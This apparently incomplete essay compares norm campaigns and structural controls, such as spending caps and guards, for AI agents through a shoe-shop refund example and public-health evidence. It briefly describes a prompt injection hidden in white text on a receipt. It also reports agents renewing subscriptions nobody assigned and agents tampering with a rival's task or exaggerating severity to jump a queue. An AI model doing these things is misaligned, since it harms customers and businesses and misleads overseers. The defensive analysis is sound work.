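# Norm campaigns and structural controls for the safe deployment of AI agents

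## What counts as a norm campaign, and what as a structural control?

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, with limited human direction. People who want agents deployed safely have two broad approaches. A norm campaign tries to change what developers or users choose to do, through guidance, training, pledges or publicity, but does not prevent the unsafe choice. A structural control is a limit in the system or its surroundings that holds whatever the developer, user or agent intends. In road safety, posters against speeding are a norm campaign and speed bumps are a structural control. Comparing how much the two approaches change outcomes requires first sorting the measures correctly, which is harder than it looks.

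### From describing an action to taking it

There is no consensus definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In an agent, a model plans the work based on instructions, mainly the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any user speaks to it. Tools connect the model to databases, mailboxes and payment services, memory carries information from one task to the next, and controls limit what the agent can access. In ordinary software a programmer fixes the steps in advance, but in an agent, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines it, the language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running.

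"Limited human direction" covers a wide range of oversight. In IMDA's scheme, a person may approve every action, only the critical ones, or none at all, with perhaps an audit afterwards. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, points out that most agents are not fully autonomous. Even a closely supervised agent differs from a chatbot because it has access to tools. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on how to halt such systems, also distinguishes agents by their ability to take actions rather than only describe them.

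A chatbot case shows why that difference matters. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a man booking a flight after his grandmother's death consulted the airline's chatbot, which suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Airline employees later told him that he could not. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him $650.88, CTV News reported. The chatbot never moved any money, and airline staff and then the tribunal considered his claim before any payment. An agent with access to the payment system could have paid him before anyone checked whether he was eligible.

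It could also have paid many times over. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for overseers to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that a mistake at one step can grow through later ones. A meeting booked in the wrong slot is easy to undo, but an email to an outsider is not. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, offers a useful measure called the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For the Air Canada chatbot, that was a misleading sentence. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) warns that customers can't count on recovering their money when an agent makes a mistake with it, because the legal protections are unclear.

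### A shop, a mailbox and a refund agent

For example, a small online shoe shop might connect an agent to its support mailbox and its account with a payment company. The agent reads each email, looks up the order, checks whether the shop's policy allows a refund, sends the money if it does, and writes a reply. The policy allows one refund per order, within 30 days, for no more than the customer paid. A wrongful refund is any payment that breaks this policy.

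The agent can make a mistake, such as misreading a date, without anyone acting in bad faith. A customer can lie about a lost parcel. Someone can also try prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. For example, they might add an instruction to issue a full refund in white type on a white receipt.

A subtler error is to take an action that the agent has permission to take but that nobody assigned. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be acceptable. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules, but the agent may infer that renewing helps with its task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026)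 distinguishes technical permission, which access control enforces, from delegation, the work someone actually assigned, which rests on process and convention. The shop's agent, for example, has permission to refund anyone, but nobody asked it to refund customers who merely grumbled.

Four parties matter here: the developer, the shop, the user and the agent. The developer builds the agent. The shop is the deploying organisation, which decides what the agent is for and, under the division of responsibilities in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), remains accountable for the results. The user is the employee who sets the agent to work and monitors it. Norm campaigns address the developer, the shop and the user. Structural controls act on the agent or on whatever it connects to, and sometimes they also bind people. For example, an employee cannot raise a limit that only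 the payment company can change. Customers are not one of the four parties, but their emails go straight into the agent's input.

### Seven ways to prevent a wrongful refund

The mildest measure is published advice, such as OpenAI's guide, which urges security chiefs to give agents only the access and time a task needs and to require an independent check before an agent sends funds. Such advice reaches developers and owners, but it stops a refund only if one of them acts on it. The guide mostly recommends structural controls, so it is in effect a norm campaign for them.

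Staff training informs the user but doesn't change what the agent can do. IMDA recommends it to organisations deploying OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, to raise employees' awareness of the risks and prevent careless misuse. For the shop, it might be an hour on what forged receipts look like and when to overrule the agent.

A rule in the agent's system prompt, such as "never refund more than $50 without asking a manager," counts here as advice to a machine because it fits neither definition neatly. It is hardly a norm campaign, because it isn't addressed to people. It isn't a structural control either, because the model that receives the rule also produces the action, with no separate check in between. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards at this level.

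A safe default comes next. It is a cautious setting that applies unless someone changes it. If the developer ships the agent in a mode that only drafts refunds, shops that never open the settings page are protected from unsupervised payments, but any shop that finds the drafts tedious can switch the mode off. Developers do not always choose the cautious setting. OpenClaw's configurations are permissive by default, and IMDA tells organisations to tighten them.

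An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. The $50 rule can keep its wording, but software outside the model now holds the payment until a manager approves it, so the agent cannot skip the pause. The manager can still make the pause worthless by approving the payment without reading the prompt. This becomes more likely with approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many approval prompts.

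A spending cap works without relying on the manager. It is a form of rate limit, which restricts how many actions an agent may take, or how much it may spend, in a given time. The payment company can apply the cap, or the shop can install a guard, a program outside the model that checks each proposed action and can block it. If the cap is $50 a refund and $500 a day, ten bad $50 refunds can go through in a day, but the eleventh fails, whatever led the agent to try it. The owner could still lose $500 a day to fraud, but she knows that limit in advance, and no amount of training can give her that certainty. A research team at T54 uses the term "guarantee gap" for the difference between what safety techniques provide, which is probable good behaviour, and what people need when they hand over high-stakes tasks, which is an enforceable limit on their losses (Fortune, 2026). The cap also delays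 some honest customers, since someone returning $80 boots has to wait for a human to handle the refund.

The last option is to give the agent credentials that cannot issue refunds. An agent's permission scope is the set of data and actions that its credentials allow, and the shop can limit that scope to reading orders. The agent then cannot issue any refunds, whether wrongful or rightful. It can still write to a customer that the money is on its way, which would leave the shop in roughly the same position as Air Canada.

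Sandboxes and platform gating are also structural controls, like the cap and the restricted key. A sandbox is an isolated environment that prevents an agent's actions from reaching files, networks or accounts outside it. The shop could use one to test the agent on old emails with play money. In platform gating, the owner of a website, app store or service decides which agents may connect and on what terms. The payment company might refuse all agents, or admit only those with a cap.

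The seven measures are ordered roughly by how much they leave to somebody's judgement, from most to least. They are not ranked by effectiveness, since a cap mistakenly set ten times too high may protect the shop less than a well-written instruction that the model follows.

### Who requires it, and who still has to choose

Whether a measure is voluntary or compulsory is separate from whether it is soft or enforced, though people often treat the two distinctions as the same. A measure is voluntary if the shop was free to leave it out. It is soft if, when a refund is about to go through, the outcome still depends on a person or a model choosing well.

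A company can tightly restrict what its agent can do even if no law requires it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm that contributed a case to IMDA's framework, runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each cycle, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salary plus a margin, and hardware blocks any action outside the authorised terms before it executes. A law could require every shop to train its staff without changing how the shops' agents issue refunds. Some legal duties also depend on people to carry them out. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), California businesses must, from January 1, 2027, try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, but customers will still get help only if somebody picks up the phone.

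Most of the seven measures can therefore go in either column of the table below, depending on who insists on them, while the row shows whether a measure is structural.

| | The shop or developer adopts it freely | A law, contract or platform requires it |
|---|---|---|
| **The outcome depends on a choice at the moment of action** | Published advice; staff training; a rule in the system prompt; an approval prompt | Training that a law demands; a system-prompt rule or approval prompt that a contract demands |
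| **The outcome does not depend on such a choice** | A safe default, while nobody changes it; a spending cap; credentials without refund powers | A default that the developer must lock; a cap or restricted credentials that the payment company imposes |

The placements of the approval prompt and the default are debatable. The prompt is a structural control on the agent, which cannot proceed without approval, but it is only advisory for the manager, who can approve anything. It goes in the upper row because the manager makes the final decision about the money. The default goes in the lower row because it doesn't rely on anyone making a good choice when a refund comes up, but it isn't a full structural control if the same employee can easily change it. The cap, too, is only a default if whoever runs the agent can raise it at will.

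Even a structural control depends on a choice, since someone had to decide to install the cap. But the owner makes that decision once, with time to think, whereas the manager who answers approval prompts has to make a new one for every refund.

### Awareness, behaviour, attempts and harm

A study of any of these measures can track four things. Awareness is what people know, such as whether staff can say when a refund needs a second look. Behaviour is what they do, such as giving a refund that second look or setting the cap. A violation attempt is a forbidden action that an agent proposes, and it becomes a realized violation if it takes effect. Harm is the resulting damage, here the money lost and the customers treated badly.

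Success at one stage may not lead to success at the next. The trained employee may pass a quiz and then approve forty refunds without reading them the same afternoon. The owner may really change their behaviour by installing a guard, while the agent still proposes as many bad refunds as before.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment in which the number of attempted violations differed from the number realized. An agent had to get work done on a restricted file, and an outside specialist offered a better payoff than the permitted internal one. With a detailed written rule in the prompt, the agent made no forbidden attempt in 384 episodes. With a guard that checked each action against the file's original permissions, it made forbidden attempts in 51 of 384 episodes, and the guard stopped them all. Neither arrangement had any realized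 violations, but the first was safe only because the model complied, and the second would have leaked files if someone had switched off the guard.

The same agent can look better or worse depending on what is counted. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies for retail and airline service agents into automatic gates on their actions. Violations as a share of the changes that went through fell 4.5-fold in the retail test and 26-fold in the airline test. That rate excludes the attempts that the gates refused, 208 in the retail test and 226 in the airline test.

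Stopping violations need not stop harm either. Kanchi had pairs of agents compete for rewards while each handled one incident from a shared queue of security incidents. Without any defence, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 episodes, and in 15 episodes the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. A model-based checker blocked all the tampering and reduced the missed deadlines to one, in a simulation where forbidden actions caused most of the harm. In the remaining case, the agent had exaggerated the severity of its own incident to jump the queue, an action well within its assigned scope.

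The shop has a similar leftover case. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look valid, suit the situation and have been approved by the user, but break policy because of facts the agent cannot see. Suppose a customer politely asks, on day 12, for a refund on $45 sandals. The refund is under the cap and everything else the agent can see checks out, but the refund is wrong because her bank has already reversed the charge, which the agent's tools do not show.

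Blocking a refund can also do harm. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that an enforcement gate blocks correct actions when its own records are wrong. If the warehouse forgets to log a return, a guard that relies on the log will deny the customer a refund she is owed, and a study that counts only wrongful refunds will score the denial as a success.

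## Why might enforcement work better than advice, or worse?

Public-health researchers have long ranked measures by how much effort they require from individuals. In *A Framework for Public Health Action* (2010), Thomas Frieden, then head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arranged them in a five-tier pyramid. He expected the tiers near the base to do the most good because they reach whole populations and take little individual effort.

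| Tier, from the base up | Examples | What the individual has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic factors | Less poverty, better schooling and housing | Very little |
| Changing the context | Fluoridated water, safer road design, smoke-free laws, tobacco taxes | Little, since missing the benefit takes effort |
| Long-lasting protection | Vaccination, colonoscopy | Turn up once, or every few years |
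| Clinical care | Drugs for high blood pressure | Keep taking the pills |
| Counselling and education | Advice on diet and exercise | Change a habit and stick to it |

The context tier comes closest to a structural control. Fluoride in the public water supply gives residents some protection against tooth decay whether or not they think about their teeth. Without it, health authorities can only urge people to brush. Measures in the upper tiers depend on people following through, and many don't. At least a third of patients do not take their medicines as advised. Clear, personal advice to quit doubles the success rate among smokers who want to stop, but 90% of them still don't succeed.

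Governments give a great deal of advice anyway. Frieden's explanation is that education needs almost no political support, while taxes, bans and fluoridation provoke opposition. School anti-smoking programmes are more popular than tobacco taxes, despite consistent evidence that the programmes do little or nothing.

The pyramid is a hypothesis with examples, separate from the results of particular health policies. Its tiers also don't fully match the distinction between norms and controls. A smoker who pays the tobacco tax can still smoke, whereas an agent without refund credentials cannot issue a refund. Frieden accepts that some programmes fit more than one tier. A hard-hitting television campaign is education, but it can also change the context by making smoking less acceptable. He also wants to keep education, which is at the top of the pyramid. It is often the only measure available,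 and teaching people to use condoms works better once condoms are easy to find.

### Changing the players or changing the rules

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists, make a similar argument about public policy in general. For about two decades they had tried to help people save more, lose weight and take their medicines. Some of their interventions failed, and others worked but had effects that were tiny next to the problem. In a 2022 article they named two ways of looking at such problems, the i-frame (for individual) and the s-frame (for system). *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, their reply to the article's critics, defines both by comparing society to a game. An i-frame intervention tries to change how the players act under the existing rules, and an s-frame intervention changes the rules. In the shoe shop, a lesson on forged receipts belongs to the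 i-frame and a spending cap to the s-frame.

Chater and Loewenstein's more contentious claim is that i-frame measures can crowd out support for s-frame ones. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with two colleagues, people who learned of a nudge that enrolled households in green electricity by default became less willing to support a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge was likely to achieve. Chater and Loewenstein add that companies exploit this effect. For example, fossil-fuel firms have promoted the personal carbon footprint, which directs attention to consumers and away from regulation. With AI agents, a well-publicised pledge or training scheme might similarly make a compulsory spending cap look unnecessary, though the experiments concerned matters such as climate and pensions.

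Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of the book *Nudge*, objected that he had never seen such crowding out while working in government, and called the surveys "unreliable non-evidence". Chater and Loewenstein answer that other senior policymakers have described cases to them, and that Sunstein relies on surveys himself. Neither side's recollections settle much. The surveys include controlled comparisons, but questionnaire answers are weak evidence of whether a legislature would drop a bill. Chater and Loewenstein concede that crowding out is not among the main reasons for slow progress on climate change.

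Two other commentators, Zhao and Chen, cite a meta-analysis that found no systematic negative spillover from one environmental behaviour to another. They also cite England's charge for plastic bags, which increased support for other charges on plastic. Chater and Loewenstein reply that the bag charge is itself a change of rules, so it cannot show that gentler measures build support for rules. Their argument does not address the meta-analysis.

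Michael Hallsworth, a behavioural scientist who has advised governments, doubted that the distinction "holds up". Whether it does depends on whose choices one is considering. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops is a rule for shopkeepers but a nudge for smokers, who can still buy them. Similarly, with AI agents, if a regulator recommends that payment companies cap refunds, a payment company can decline, but if the company imposes a cap, the shop cannot.

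The economist Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author, argued that small results from nudge trials prove little, because researchers can test only what they are allowed to. Chater and Loewenstein think the same limits will apply when governments adopt the policies. They also cite Saccardo and colleagues' analysis of 111 trials covering 22 million people, in which nudges looked stronger when researchers measured a narrow outcome over a short period.

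Johnson and Dana also warned that a poor regulation can do far wider damage than a poor nudge, which just wastes resources. Chater and Loewenstein agree, adding only that the worst regulations tend to come from the interests they are supposed to restrain, which leaves the objection largely unanswered. For example, a payment company that banned all refunds by agents would inconvenience every shop at once, including the careful ones. Many of the commentators wanted both kinds of measure, and Chater and Loewenstein say they do too, provided nobody presents nudges as a replacement for regulation.

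### Why people obey rules they could break

Enforcement often means a penalty for breaking a rule, which still leaves people able to break it. Three theories explain why they might obey it anyway. These theories are about people, so here they apply to the developer, the shop and the user.

In the version of deterrence theory that the economist Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected punishment, which is roughly the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. A $200 fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection therefore counts as about $20. Traffic data support the theory. In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* (2001), Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote found that drivers in Israel and the United States ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of getting caught went up.

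The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people comply largely because they see an authority as legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make rules, and that this belief depends on whether it treats them fairly. On this view, enforcement that seems arbitrary can reduce compliance. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, 55–70% followed an arbitrary rule without being forced to, even though obeying it cost them something, and the other 30–45% broke it. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman attributes such rule-following to a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules and a wish to live up to others' expectations. An arbitrary rule is a weak test of Tyler's theory, though, because participants had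 little reason to respect or resent whoever wrote it.

Expressive theories of law focus on what a rule communicates. Sunstein argued in the 1990s that a law can change social norms by declaring some conduct unacceptable, even if the police rarely enforce it. Richard McAdams, another legal scholar, later described two ways this can happen. A law can help people coordinate, as when everyone needs to drive on the same side of the road, and it can give them information. Smokers can infer from a smoking ban, for instance, that many of their neighbours object to smoking. But a penalty can also give people the wrong information.

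### The daycare fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent came late. The contract did not mention any consequence for lateness. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of week five, six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels, and the teacher who stayed late got none of the money. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

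Late pickups at the six centres with a fine doubled from an average of 8.0 a week each before the fine to 16.4 while it applied, then averaged 18.7 after it ended. The four centres without a fine averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same periods. In the first week of the fine the average dipped to 6.5, and anyone who stopped counting then might have concluded that the fine worked. Over the next three weeks the average climbed to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2.

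Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and parents still believed this after it ended. The second is that the fine changed the norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The fine was close to the market rate, since a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely arrived more than half an hour late.

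The study was small and tested one low fine in one city. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Their 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* also lists a seventh centre with a fine, where late pickups barely changed (6.25 a week before, 6.3 during and 5 after). The published table omits this centre, though the published paper mentions that two of the original twelve centres had incomplete records. Including the seventh centre would lower the average number of late pickups during the fine from 16.4 to 14.9, still nearly double the earlier level.

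A laboratory test had more mixed results. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who didn't do it left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine, some a low fine and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but fines made people who cared about others less likely to do the task and selfish people more likely to do it. When the money went to the experimenter, so that it no longer looked like compensation for the partner, the fine improved compliance among the people who cared about others.

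A penalty can backfire when it is small, looks like a fair price, and falls on people who were already behaving fairly well for other reasons. If a payment company charged shops $5 for each wrongful refund, a busy owner might decide to pay the $5 rather than check. A cap or a restricted credential works differently because it blocks the forbidden action instead of charging for it. But staff who know that the agent can't pay out more than $500 a day may still start to treat $500 of bad refunds as normal.

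### A model of expected harm

A simple formula shows where each approach acts:

*Expected harm = actions × chance of a violation attempt × share of attempts that take effect × damage per realized violation*

Norm campaigns mainly lower the second factor, for example by prompting developers to test an agent on awkward cases. Structural controls lower the third factor when a guard blocks an action, and the fourth when a cap limits the size of a payment.

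Suppose the shoe shop's agent takes 10,000 actions, 0.1% of them are attempts at a wrongful refund, and each wrongful refund costs the shop $50. Advice to the developer and staff halves the attempts, and a guard stops 90% of any wrongful refunds the agent attempts. All these numbers are invented.

| Measures | Attempts | Wrongful refunds paid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | $500 |
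| Advice | 5 | 5 | $250 |
| Guard | 10 | 1 | $50 |
| Both | 5 | 0.5 | $25 |

Half a refund means the shop should expect one wrongful refund in every 20,000 actions. Advice that cut attempts by 90% would protect the shop just as well as the guard. People disagree about how large a reduction each measure can achieve, and how confident anyone can be that it will last.

Even a low attempt rate can make at least one attempt likely over many actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being an attempt and the actions are independent, the chance of no attempt in 1,000 actions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Halving the attempt rate lowers that to about 39%.

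A low attempt rate is also hard to demonstrate by testing. Abdullah X's agent with the detailed written rule made no attempts in 384 episodes, but an agent with a true attempt rate of 0.78% would do the same about one time in twenty, and would make about 78 attempts in 10,000 actions. The guard's clean record in that experiment has the same statistical limit. But an engineer can read the guard's rules and work out which actions it will refuse, which nobody can do with a model's inclination to comply.

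The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. An agent that misreads one date format will misread it on every order that uses it. Suppose the 10,000 actions come in 100 daily batches of 100, and each batch has a 0.1% chance of being entirely wrong. The expected number of attempted wrongful refunds is still ten, but there is a 90% chance of none and a nearly 10% chance of at least 100. The shop's $500 daily cap is most useful on a day when a batch goes wrong, since it would let only ten of that day's 100 refunds through.

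Advice and the guard may also catch the same errors. Suppose nine of the ten attempts are blatant and one is subtle, and the guard stops only the blatant ones. If the advice prevents five blatant attempts, the guard would have stopped those five anyway, so the two measures together still let one wrongful refund through instead of half of one.

Adversaries are a bigger problem for the formula because they choose their attempts. A dishonest customer who finds a message that gets past the guard will send it again and perhaps pass it on. This increases the number of attempts, and nearly 100% of the attempts using that message take effect. A cap works better here because it does not depend on detecting the trick.

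Defenders adapt too. Gneezy and Rustichini's draft describes a game devised by the political scientist George Tsebelis, in which drivers decide whether to speed and police decide whether to enforce the limit. If the police always enforced it, nobody would speed and the effort would be wasted, but if they never did, everybody would speed. In equilibrium, drivers speed just often enough that the police do equally well whether or not they enforce the limit. That rate of speeding depends on the costs and benefits to the police, so a heavier fine leads to less enforcement and just as much speeding. Other scholars have disputed this conclusion, and the red-light data count against it as a general rule. Still, a shop owner who installs a guard may well stop reading the refund log, and then nobody will notice when the guard fails.

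The formula also leaves out wrongful refusals. If the shop's guard refuses 1% of proper actions, it will refuse about 100 of them to stop nine wrongful refunds.

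## What happened when public health replaced advice with requirements?

Between 2005 and 2008, New York City's health department used first a norm campaign and then a legal requirement against artificial trans fat in restaurant food. Manufacturers make this fat by adding hydrogen to liquid vegetable oil. It is cheap, keeps for a long time and withstands frying well, but it increases the risk of heart disease by raising "bad" cholesterol and lowering "good" cholesterol. Up to a third of the trans fat that New Yorkers ate came from restaurants.

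*Voluntary or Regulated?* (Armstrong, 2012), a Columbia University case study, draws on interviews with the officials involved. Lynn Silver, who ran the bureau for chronic disease, wanted a legal mandate from the start. Her staff wanted to educate people first, because hardly anyone knew which foods contained trans fat. The food safety team doubted that restaurants would change without a rule but worried about the work of enforcing one. Frieden, then the city's health commissioner, decided to try persuasion.

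In May and June 2005, inspectors checked 500 restaurants and found artificial trans fat in about half of those where they could tell, since a third had no labels on their products. In August, the department began its campaign. It wrote to 30,000 food outlets and 15,000 suppliers and supermarkets, urged diners to ask about the oil, and taught more than 7,800 food handlers about trans fat in a course they already had to take. The state restaurant association welcomed the effort. When inspectors checked 1,021 restaurants in April and May 2006, the share was 51%. Elliott Marcus, who was in charge of the inspectors, recalled that owners told them "Yeah, okay, fine" and carried on as before.

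In December 2006, New York City's Board of Health ordered restaurants to phase out artificial trans fat, and the health department gave them technical help. By November 2008, when the rule was in full effect, the share of restaurants using it had fallen from 50% to less than 2%, according to the department's own evaluation, *Cholesterol control beyond the clinic* (2009).

Diners benefited from the trans-fat rule without doing anything. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* cites a study that matched thousands of fast-food receipts to products and found that the trans fat in an average purchase fell from 2.9 grams in 2007 to 0.5 grams in 2009. *The impact of interventions to promote healthier ready‐to‐eat meals* adds that the results were similar in poor and richer neighbourhoods, though they varied between types of chain, and that saturated fat per purchase rose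 slightly. The rule was close to a structural control for diners, since restaurants had almost stopped serving trans fat, but it was still a legal duty that a restaurant owner could break.

The comparison is a little unfair to the campaign, which had eight months to work before the second survey, while the rule had almost two years. McDonald's told the department that it needed about nine months just to change the oil for its fries. A federal labelling rule for packaged food also took effect in 2006 and pushed manufacturers to reformulate, so trans-fat-free products were probably easier to buy by 2008. Some restaurants would have switched without the city's rule, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would have. The campaign also helped by teaching cooks that "partially hydrogenated vegetable oil" on a label means trans fat, and the city relied on that groundwork when it gave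 restaurants only six months to change their frying oils.

### Writing a rule that an inspector can check

The department could not simply forbid artificial trans fat, because butter contains some natural trans fat, labels do not separate the two kinds, and even a laboratory has trouble telling them apart. Gail Goldstein, one of Silver's staff, came up with a two-step check of product labels, which restaurants had to keep. The inspector first looked for partially hydrogenated oil in the ingredients. If it was listed, the inspector then checked that the product had no more than about half a gram of trans fat per serving.

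Marcus estimated that even this simple check would add 10 to 15 minutes at each of 24,000 restaurants, which comes to 4,000 to 6,000 hours per round of inspections. The department had no additional money for it, so the inspectors took on the extra work.

### Did fewer people die?

Between 2007 and 2011, New York City and six other county health departments in New York State banned trans fat in restaurants, while other counties did not. Restrepo and Matthias Rieger compared how death rates changed in the two groups, as Restrepo explains in *Do trans-fat bans save lives?* (2014). Before the bans, cardiovascular death rates moved in parallel in both groups. In the year a ban began, the rate in counties with bans dropped below its earlier trend. The published version, *Trans fat and cardiovascular disease mortality* (2016), puts the reduction at 4.5%, or 13 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a year.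 A separate study of hospital admissions, which the trans fat review also covers, found 6.2% fewer heart attacks and strokes three or more years after the restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 9.2%).

From 2010 to 2012 New York City worked with hospitals to report causes of death more accurately, which could by itself have lowered the number of recorded heart deaths. Restrepo and Rieger adjusted for this. They also found that deaths from all causes among older people fell by about 15 per 100,000, a figure that does not depend on the cause a doctor records.

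Other health policies were in force in the same years. Loomis and Juster (2012), in *Association of Indoor Smoke-Free Air Laws with Hospital Admissions*, estimated that New York's statewide smoking law reduced heart attack admissions by 15.5% after more than three years. *Comprehensive Smoke-Free Laws Linked to Sustained Drop in CVD Mortality* (2026), a trade-press report in AJMC, gives an average of 12 fewer cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 a year after such laws, almost exactly the size of the trans fat estimate. A statewide law also applied in the comparison counties, so it distorts the trans fat result only if it helped one group of counties more than the other. That is possible, but the difference would have to be large to explain the whole effect.

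Austria's trans fat ban produced no measurable fall in cardiovascular deaths. The researchers who studied it pointed out that smoking had increased in Austria but not in the comparison countries, which may have hidden the benefit. They may be right, but background trends can also create the appearance of a benefit. In Denmark, trans fat consumption fell by about 90% between 1991 and 2007, and *Quantifying benefits of the Danish transfat ban for coronary heart disease mortality* uses a model to estimate that this prevented about 1,200 deaths. But the Danish ban did not begin until 2003, and the modellers state that they did not test what would have happened without it.

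### Ranking the ways to cut salt

Salt gives a wider comparison, because governments have tried many ways to get people to eat less of it. Adults in rich countries eat around 10 grams a day or more, and the World Health Organization recommends no more than 5. In *Systematic review of dietary salt reduction policies*, Hyseni, Elliot-Green and colleagues (2017) reviewed 49 empirical studies and 21 based on models. They examined whether "upstream" measures, which change the food supply for everybody, work better than "downstream" ones, which depend on individuals changing their habits.

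| Measure | Typical change in salt eaten (grams a day) |
|---|---|
| Several measures together | −4 in Finland and Japan, −3 in Turkey, −1.3 in the UK |
| Long-term dietary advice, in trials | −2 |
| Mandatory reformulation (food makers must use less salt) | −1.45 |
| Voluntary reformulation | −0.8 |
| School programmes | −0.7 |
| Short-term dietary advice | −0.6 |
| Nutrition labels | −0.4 |
| Taxes | −0.3 |
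| Counselling in the community | −0.3 |
| Media campaigns | −0.1 |
| Workplace programmes | +0.5 |

Mandatory reformulation achieved more than voluntary reformulation, and both achieved far more than media campaigns, much as Frieden's pyramid would predict. Two rows don't fit the pyramid. Taxes, which belong near its base, achieved no more than counselling, and long-term advice outperformed compulsory reformulation. Hyseni and colleagues expect advice to do less well outside trials, where nobody selects the participants or keeps in touch with them for years. Good teaching can still achieve a lot. In a randomised trial in China, lessons for schoolchildren reduced salt intake by 1.9 grams a day among the children and 2.9 grams among the adults in their families, relative to a control group.

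The numbers are also less certain than they appear in a ranked table. The 1.45 figure comes from three studies, and nearly every row covers a wide range of results. The countries at the top combined advice, labels and reformulation, so their results cannot show how much each part contributed. The mandatory and voluntary figures come from different countries, so the 0.65-gram difference between them is not a reliable estimate of the gain from making a target compulsory.

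### Rules that changed little

Argentina offers a cleaner test of that question because it wrote into law salt targets that food makers had already accepted in a voluntary agreement. Gressier, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of mandatory v. voluntary food reformulation policies*, report that 85% of products met the targets when the law was introduced and 90% did four years later. Some firms may have adjusted their recipes in advance, since they had two years' notice, but the more obvious explanation for the high initial compliance is that the targets were easy. Industry had helped to set them, and Argentinian food that met them was still quite salty. The government later tightened several limits.

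South Africa set tougher limits, but compliance was lower. In a sample of 110 products, 72% met the limits, but fewer than 30% of the crisps did. The law left fines to local authorities, which may have had no experience of this kind of oversight. One study found that South Africans' daily salt intake fell by 0.2 grams over four years, far less than the 1.45 grams in the table. In the Netherlands, which had both mandatory and voluntary standards, salt intake did not change between 2011 and 2016. The rules covered only a few types of food, and Dutch intake was already fairly low.

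Gressier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mandatory policies generally work better, and every mandatory policy in their review that had been assessed for its effect on food composition improved the targeted foods. But only 12 of their 71 studies concern mandatory policies. Many of the studies could not separate reformulation from other policies introduced around the same time, and only 10 of the 27 mandatory measures in the review had evaluations. There is also a selection problem, because governments often turn to compulsion after a voluntary scheme has failed, so binding rules are disproportionately found where industry had refused to act.

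Industry did act voluntarily in Europe, where margarine makers in the Netherlands and other countries began removing trans fat in 1995, according to *Molecular Approaches Reduce Saturates and Eliminate trans Fats in Food Oils*. Between 1990 and 2010, Western Europeans got 1.1% of their energy from trans fat, compared with 2.9% for North Americans. In Poland, *Assessment of the Presence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils (PHOs)* found these oils in only 6.9% of the products it tested before an EU limit took effect. The limit reduced their use further, but manufacturers of most affected products switched to tropical oils, mainly palm oil, which is about half saturated fat.

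Labels can influence manufacturers as well as shoppers, since few companies want to print an unfavorable number on the packet. In the review by Gressier and colleagues, 80% of studies of policies that gave consumers nutrition information reported success, compared with 62% for voluntary standards. In the review by Hyseni and colleagues, however, labels reduced salt by half as much as voluntary reformulation. The rankings differ because Gressier and colleagues counted even a trivial fall in salt as a success if it was statistically significant, while Hyseni and colleagues compared the sizes of the falls.

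### England's Responsibility Deal

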